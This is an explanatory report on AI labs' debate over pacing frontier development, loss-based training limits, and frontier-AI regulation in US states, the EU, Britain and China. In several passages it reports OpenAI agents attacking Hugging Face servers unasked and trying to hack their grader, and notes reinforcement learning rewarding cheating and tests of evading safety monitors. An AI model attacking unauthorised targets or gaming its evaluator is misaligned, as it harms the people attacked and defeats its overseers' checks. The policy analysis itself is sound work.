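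In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Days later Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the model, a team that slows down while its rival continues is making a mistake. But OpenAI's delay was short, and by the start of September it was preparing a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers.

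On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the delay applies to training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to release. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks is worth:

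14 × 6 / 52 = 1.6 points

That is less than OpenAI gained with a typical release in early 2026, but it matters when first place can change within two weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not think six weeks would ruin the company. But one morning's trading is poor evidence that investors reward caution, particularly after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

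### What would a lab without rivals do?

Some of the danger would exist without any race, because researchers have no reliable way to make a model's goals match its developer's. Competition makes it harder to wait for a solution, so its effect is easiest to see in decisions about timing, such as Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and the short gaps between OpenAI's launches.

Investors also put pressure on the labs. Before their planned share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to show Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A monopoly with impatient shareholders would also want to release products early, though it could wait without losing customers to a rival.

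Labs in the same race also differ widely in how careful they are. On a safety index reported by Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored far higher than xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Competition alone can't explain that gap. The gap fits the experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks, but the leaders also have more money for safety research and get more attention when something goes wrong.

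Accidents may have done more than rivalry to make the leading labs cautious in 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the Hugging Face incident started a broader change in how labs think about developing stronger models safely. Within weeks of that incident, OpenAI decided to slow Astra.

Delayed launches are also weak evidence about the race to automate research, because a lab can use a model without selling it. In August Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described this as normal research practice, not as restraint. In November Amodei said the company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model. His statement is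 better evidence of caution, because such limits slow the work that could put Anthropic ahead.

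## Could the labs slow down together?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American labs agreed publicly that AI development should slow down. By early December only Anthropic seems to have delayed a training run, and the labs had not agreed on what to limit. They could probably manage a joint slowdown of a few months. A longer one would need governments to enforce it and, most likely, China to take part.

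### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which he calls pacing. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

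His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

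He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

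Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Without evaluators, nobody could tell whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, though evaluators don't slow anything down themselves.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

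METR's assessment later supported his claim that progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic, though how much of the speedup was due to AI is still disputed. His botnet forecast is a personal worry, and he gave no calculation for it.

### How did the other companies respond?

Sam Altman replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Grech (2026) quotes both replies in *Dario Is Right* and notes that neither man had defended the idea again by 17 September, even after President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September. Trump also said that pacing would hand China an advantage.

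Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already disagreed. Parekh does not list Meta among the supporters that weekend. More than 1,000 AI workers have also signed a petition for pacing.

The White House later moved somewhat closer to the labs' position. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the labs agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps like embedded evaluators.

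### Has any lab slowed down?

The labs' releases showed no sign of a slowdown that autumn, with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all releasing stronger models between October and mid-November. These releases are weak evidence of how the labs responded to the essay, because they had probably begun training many of the models before September. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is also weak evidence, because its data cover the year up to October.

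The clearest change is Anthropic's delay of its next model. The company has moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The models Anthropic already sells are unaffected.

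Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports. This costs much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would raise the pace of research from 1.7 to 2 times its normal rate:

progress lost = 14 × (1 − 1.7 / 2) = 2.1 days

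If the new model would double the pace of research, a lab would lose seven days by waiting. So the rule has little effect while models speed up research gradually. It has more effect if the speedups become sudden, which is when time to test a model matters most.

### What pretraining loss measures

To slow down together, the labs need a measure that shows when each of them must stop. Training compute is the traditional choice, but a compute limit doesn't account for better algorithms, and according to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 used less compute than outsiders had assumed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the labs compare their models by pretraining loss instead, and published OpenAI's own figures.

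A model's pretraining loss shows how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is:

(0.22 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.84

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2.3 in this example. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

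Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss should track general intelligence even when AI does most of the research. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). At a loss of 0.69, a model typically gives the right token a 50% chance, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, whose loss was 0.904.

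He proposes that developers adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Developers would go further only after meeting a concrete condition, such as having a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

A limit at that level could soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, had a loss of roughly 0.88:

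(0.88 − 0.70) / 0.156 = 1.15 years

At that pace, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around the middle of 2027, and its internal models sooner. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change of pace is a measurement artefact.

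### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's loss curve in reply. He welcomed Pachocki's openness and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give Kaplan's examples, with scores on AECI:

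| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. That gain equals about 19 months of progress at the public index's recent pace of 14 points a year. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

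Labs can also manipulate the figure. oaoage reports that training choices and the test's format both change it. Even honest measurements are hard to compare, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 40% chance. If one lab treats the word as a single token, its loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92. If another lab splits the word into two tokens, the total loss is the same, but the average per token is 0.46. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit.

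Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove that problem, but deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Labs usually want their models to score well on tests, but a lab near a limit would want its model to look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model, to find subtler ones.

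Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could make development more dangerous. Labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller models. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high mark, which can include cheating, so the resulting model may be harder to align than one that gained the same ability from pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warned that labs could use the wait to find better training methods.

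These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had also proposed "other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think his plan would do some good even as it stands. But they find it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

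### Anthropic's alternatives

According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would check all three.

Each has its own weaknesses. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and a lab that wanted to continue could easily argue for the lower end. Capability scores are available only after training, when the lab already has the model. Loss is easier to forecast, so a lab can tell before a training run whether the run is likely to cross a limit.

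Anthropic had already begun to publish such information. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Deciding who led a project takes judgment, so other labs could reach very different figures for similar work.

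Compute is easier to count. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But outsiders still need to see what the chips are used for, and Anthropic cancelled METR's check of how the company divides its compute.

### Enforcement and competition law

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine a lab or stop a training run, and the lab can withdraw METR's access.

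A private agreement between labs could also be illegal. US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to hold back better models might look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. Rivals that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or ways to keep out new competitors. Labs could instead adopt limits separately, as Pachocki's proposal allows, but a court might still see an agreement if each lab's promise depended on the others'. If a government set the limit, the labs would not need an agreement.

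A legal limit would also cover labs that don't want to slow down. Voluntary pacing leaves those labs out, and this is its main weakness, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that slows down alone loses to a less careful one. In his November essay, Amodei therefore asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the law would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

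### What happens to the progress a limit holds back?

A limit on training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and a limit lasts six months, by the end a lab could train its next model as if it had √6, or about 2.4, times as much compute. Much of the delay could then disappear within a few weeks.

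An overhang also helps competitors. The leading lab reaches a common limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. Unused methods can leak, or a spy can steal them, and a lab that breaks the agreement can jump ahead immediately.

Lifland and his co-writers at the AI Futures Project would therefore limit algorithmic progress in pretraining as well as the training runs themselves, and have an independent third party judge compliance. They also consider two other ways to slow down:

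| Rule | What builds up meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Limit pretraining loss | better algorithms |
| Move compute from capabilities research to other work | compute that a lab can quickly move back |
| Make labs wait before deploying a model | models more capable than those in use |

Almost any slowdown creates an overhang of some kind. Larsen and colleagues argue that the overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time does good, and that governments could avoid a burst by lifting the limit gradually.

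A limit on algorithms is the hardest of these rules to enforce, because a better training method may be a few pages of code, which is easier to hide than a data centre, and a researcher can discover one while working on something else. An international agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it limited compute. But it wouldn't restrict algorithmic gains, so the limits would have to get tighter as methods improved.

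### China

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead if it wants to stay ahead. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was roughly five to seven months behind the best American models, counting unreleased ones. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, that lead would be gone in 10 to 14 months. The Americans would have gained five to seven months for safety work, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

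Chinese labs learn from American companies' published methods and models, however, so they would probably slow down too if there were less to copy. Tighter chip controls could also widen the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Huang has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and his company, Nvidia, would lose sales under stricter controls.

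Together, these points suggest that the United States could slow down for several months on its own without losing its lead. A two-year slowdown would require Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead.

### Who would benefit from a slowdown?

Some critics think pacing would mainly serve the companies that propose it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the labs may be sincere but argues that they would also gain time to deal with the consequences of their models' rapid progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei was also not worried enough to postpone the company's share sale, which raised $81 billion in November.

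Whether a slowdown favours the leading labs depends on the rule. A common capability limit shrinks their lead because rivals can catch up, but expensive audits favour them because a small newcomer can't afford the same staff of lawyers and safety researchers. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to explain as pure self-interest, since its competitors are free to continue.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticises Amodei for safety practices at Anthropic that he considers better than most but "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He thinks a lab that sets a good example while racing ahead also encourages others to race.

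Slowing down could delay large benefits, a loss Amodei feels personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the world's 8 billion people. By this crude count, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

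That threshold is easy to meet for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%. But someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a delay would only let a less careful developer take the lead, will conclude that pacing would mean more deaths and no benefit.

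## Does faster progress make government oversight more urgent?

Faster progress makes government oversight more urgent, but more so for some policies than others. Incident reporting, access for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers impose little burden and would be worth having even if AI improved slowly. Licences and enforced pauses are far more burdensome, and the case for them is strong only if very dangerous AI may be a few years away.

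### The argument from pace

People who want governments to act soon usually rely on four premises:

1. Governments take years to write rules and bring them into force.
2. AI may become able to cause a catastrophe sooner than most forecasts imply.
3. Some of the damage would be permanent.
4. Early rules would prevent enough of it to justify their cost.

If all of these are true, governments can't wait until they are sure what AI can do. Advocates of oversight talk mostly about speed and danger, while many opponents accept that AI is moving fast but doubt that early rules would do much good.

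New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, is a good example of the delay. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 378 days after Hochul first signed it. METR's time horizons doubled about every 105 days from 2024 to 2026, which gives:

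doublings = 378 / 105 = 3.6

growth in the time horizon = 2^3.6 = 12 times

The record 50% time horizon when Hochul signed was 4 hours 49 minutes, so on this trend it would be about 58 hours on the day the law starts. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 16 hours. The same calculation for other laws gives:

| Interval | Days | Growth at the recent pace | Growth at the older pace |
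|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signing to start | 94 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| RAISE Act, signing to start | 378 | 12 times | 3.4 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, signing to start of audit duty | 544 | 36 times | 5.9 times |
| EU AI Act, entry into force to first possible fines for general-purpose models | 731 | 125 times | 11 times |

These figures measure how much the technology changes while a law is pending, not how much the danger grows. A duty to report accidents is as useful for a model with a 58-hour horizon as for one with a five-hour horizon. New York's delay also has less effect because its amended act is close to California's, which already applies to the same large companies. Illinois's audits have no such substitute, so the wait for them leaves a gap in oversight.

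The evidence that danger could arrive early is mixed. OpenAI raised its rating for weapons risks in 2025, which the median AI Digest respondent had thought only 30% likely, and Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. But AI beat forecasts mostly on revenue and on tests of mathematics and programming, which are weak evidence of how soon a model could help someone make a working weapon.

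Most harm from AI so far has been repairable, but some could be permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, or a virus once it is spreading. That matters because governments normally learn from accidents, and after some accidents they would have no chance to apply the lesson.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and almost 100 other experts published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made before there is good evidence of a risk may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if governments wait for that evidence, the harm may come first.

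Rapid progress makes both mistakes more likely because evidence and rules go out of date quickly. The evidence from METR's trial with programmers, for example, was soon dated because the tools they used were old within a year. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so evidence may get weaker just as governments need it more.

The measured pace of AI progress depends on how people test it. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use. Raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced AI appears to improve. A regulator that relied on tests with a low limit could believe it had more time to act than it did.

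Bengio and his co-authors describe two partial solutions. Governments or companies can decide in advance which safeguards will apply if a test finds a specific danger, or they can make developers show that a model is safe before releasing it. A third option is to begin with rules that produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, for example, is useful even if the reports show there was little to worry about, so the dilemma hardly applies to it.

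### State laws in the United States

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for oversight. None requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
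| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, in part | the same kind of disclosures, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |

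In each state, the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's deadline for reporting incidents shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators removed several provisions to satisfy opponents, including independent audits starting in 2030, according to the same analysis.

New York also dropped an audit requirement, after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement despite heavy lobbying by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety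 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The audits check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. Illinois also does not require a framework until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm DWT. DWT still considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models in every state.

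California's AI safety law failed its first serious test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and this attack did little damage. But a reporting system should collect near misses, because regulators can learn a great deal from them, as aviation regulators do from planes that almost collided.

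Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to prepare new rules, reviving parts of that bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals. Under them, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

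### Washington, Brussels, London and Beijing

The US federal government has mostly tried to limit state rules. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress had not passed such a standard. On 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

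In June 2026 a bipartisan House group proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In exchange, the leading labs would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By late November Congress was considering a federal minimum that states could exceed. The trade group CCIA still wanted a single national rulebook, but technology companies had lost that argument in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

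The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and since 2 August 2025 it has required developers to document their general-purpose models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed longer delays for a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring.

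Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the labs' cooperation. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

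China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when it began requiring security assessments and registration for many of them. Those rules largely control what chatbots say. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, AsiaOne reported. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, but export controls determine who gets a technology and don't regulate how carefully Chinese labs develop it.

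### Is 10^26 operations still the right threshold?

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California counts the original training plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This figure is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

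But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that the threshold is already too high. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting every stage of training doesn't solve the problem.

Anthropic's strongest models may still exceed the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under California's law. But the law requires transparency reports only for models that exceed the threshold. Anthropic publishes reports on its smaller models anyway, but a less careful developer could stop publishing them.

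Algorithmic progress makes any fixed threshold looser over time. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the time until a capability that needs 10^26 operations needs only 10^25 is:

ln(10) / ln(6) = 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The EU's lower threshold would stay useful only about 15 months longer. It may already be missing some capable models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, is just under the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate but is about as capable as GPT-5. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

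American legislators knew about this weakness. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. A state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

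Thresholds based on training compute also don't account for the computing power a model uses after training. The AI Security Institute's results imply that the same model can be harmless with a little computing power and dangerous with a lot.

Governments could instead regulate any company above a certain size, or any model that performs well enough on a dangerous task. Company size is easy to check but leaves out small firms with powerful models. Performance is closest to what governments care about, but developers can measure it only after training and may understate it. Using several criteria together would be more complicated but probably safer.

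### Models that never go on sale

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model. California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, the EU's duties start when a model reaches the market, and China's chatbot rules exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public. Yet the strongest models stay inside the labs for months, and some staff want to keep them there. Anthropic's chart of its internal models includes one from August and one from September that were still unreleased on 5 December, according to 机器之心.

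Faster progress widens the gap between companies' internal and public models, even if companies keep models private for no longer than before. At 14 ECI points a year, a model that stays internal for three months is 3.5 points ahead of the public one. At twice that pace, it would be 7 points ahead.

Unreleased models can also do damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. Such a rule also would not cover the most worrying use of AI, building its own successors, if the company never released the model doing the work.

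California's SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the companies assess themselves, and METR's dispute with Anthropic over its August risk report shows that an outsider can interpret the same private figures quite differently.

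Newsom's proposals would go further by requiring outside tests during training. His cap on recursive self-improvement may be weaker than it sounds, because it applies to AI that can design its successor "without human input". Anthropic says Claude already leads 26% of its research and development. A lab could automate nearly everything else and stay outside the definition if a few people approved the important decisions. A cap based on a measured rate of progress would be harder to avoid, but METR's estimates of that rate vary too widely for fair enforcement.

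### Would early rules lock in mistakes?

Opponents of early regulation argue that legislators who don't understand a technology will write bad rules, and that bad rules are hard to remove. Companies build compliance departments around the rules, and the firms that cope best then defend them against newcomers. On this view, fast progress is a reason to wait, because a rule written for today's models will be wrong for next year's.

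Hochul partly agreed. When she signed the RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The compute thresholds are another example, since they look wrong after only a year or two.

The RAISE Act also supports the other side, because New York corrected it nine months before it took effect. Legislators can plan for mistakes by setting an expiry date or letting a regulator adjust the technical details. The EU's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

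A weak law can also become entrenched. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. He argues that Anthropic's bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. The three-year block on state laws in the June draft has a similar problem. In three years, the time horizon would double about ten times at the recent pace and five times at the older one. If legislators can't foresee what rules AI will need, that is a reason to be wary of a law that stops them from responding.

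### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few trusted organizations. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, and that the limits also concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. They want governments to strengthen the places where an attack would do damage, for example by helping defenders use AI to find software flaws before criminals do.

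The small gap between open and closed models supports their argument. If anyone can download a capability within months of its first release, restricting the leading labs delays wider access by only those months, so hospitals, banks and water companies need to be ready in any case.

But those months can be useful. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview made society more resilient by giving selected organisations about two months to repair their software before a similar model went on sale. Resilience also takes time to build. A large software company can repair a flaw in days, while a hospital may run the same outdated equipment for ten years. If AI improves faster than organisations can strengthen their defences, people who favour resilience also have a reason to favour some delay.

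Resilience also offers less protection against some dangers. Better security limits what an AI hacker can do, but it helps less if a lab loses control of a system that is better at security than the lab's own staff. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario unlikely. They still favour transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and better monitoring of failures, so they disagree with advocates of urgent oversight mainly about licences and limits.

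### Would regulation help China?

The Trump administration objects mainly that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. It argues that AI will determine which country is stronger economically and militarily, so slowing American companies helps an authoritarian rival. It adds that 50 different state laws would burden American developers while Chinese developers ignored them. Trump softened his tone in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" if they don't leave the country far behind China.

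The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Reporting an accident takes a few people a few days. A 30-day safety test before each release would delay the newest public model by 30 days, but the delays wouldn't add up, because the lab could keep developing the next model during the test. American labs would lose one month of their lead, which is roughly five to seven months counting unreleased models. A limit on training or internal use would slow development itself, so the loss would grow for as long as the limit lasted.

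The argument is therefore a good objection to long, one-sided pauses but a weak one to transparency. Better security can even protect the American lead, since China would gain more from stealing a model or training method than from American companies spending a few weeks on paperwork.

### Who gains from claims of danger?

Some critics suspect that the labs exaggerate the danger because doing so makes their products look powerful and leads to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies those rules are supposed to control.

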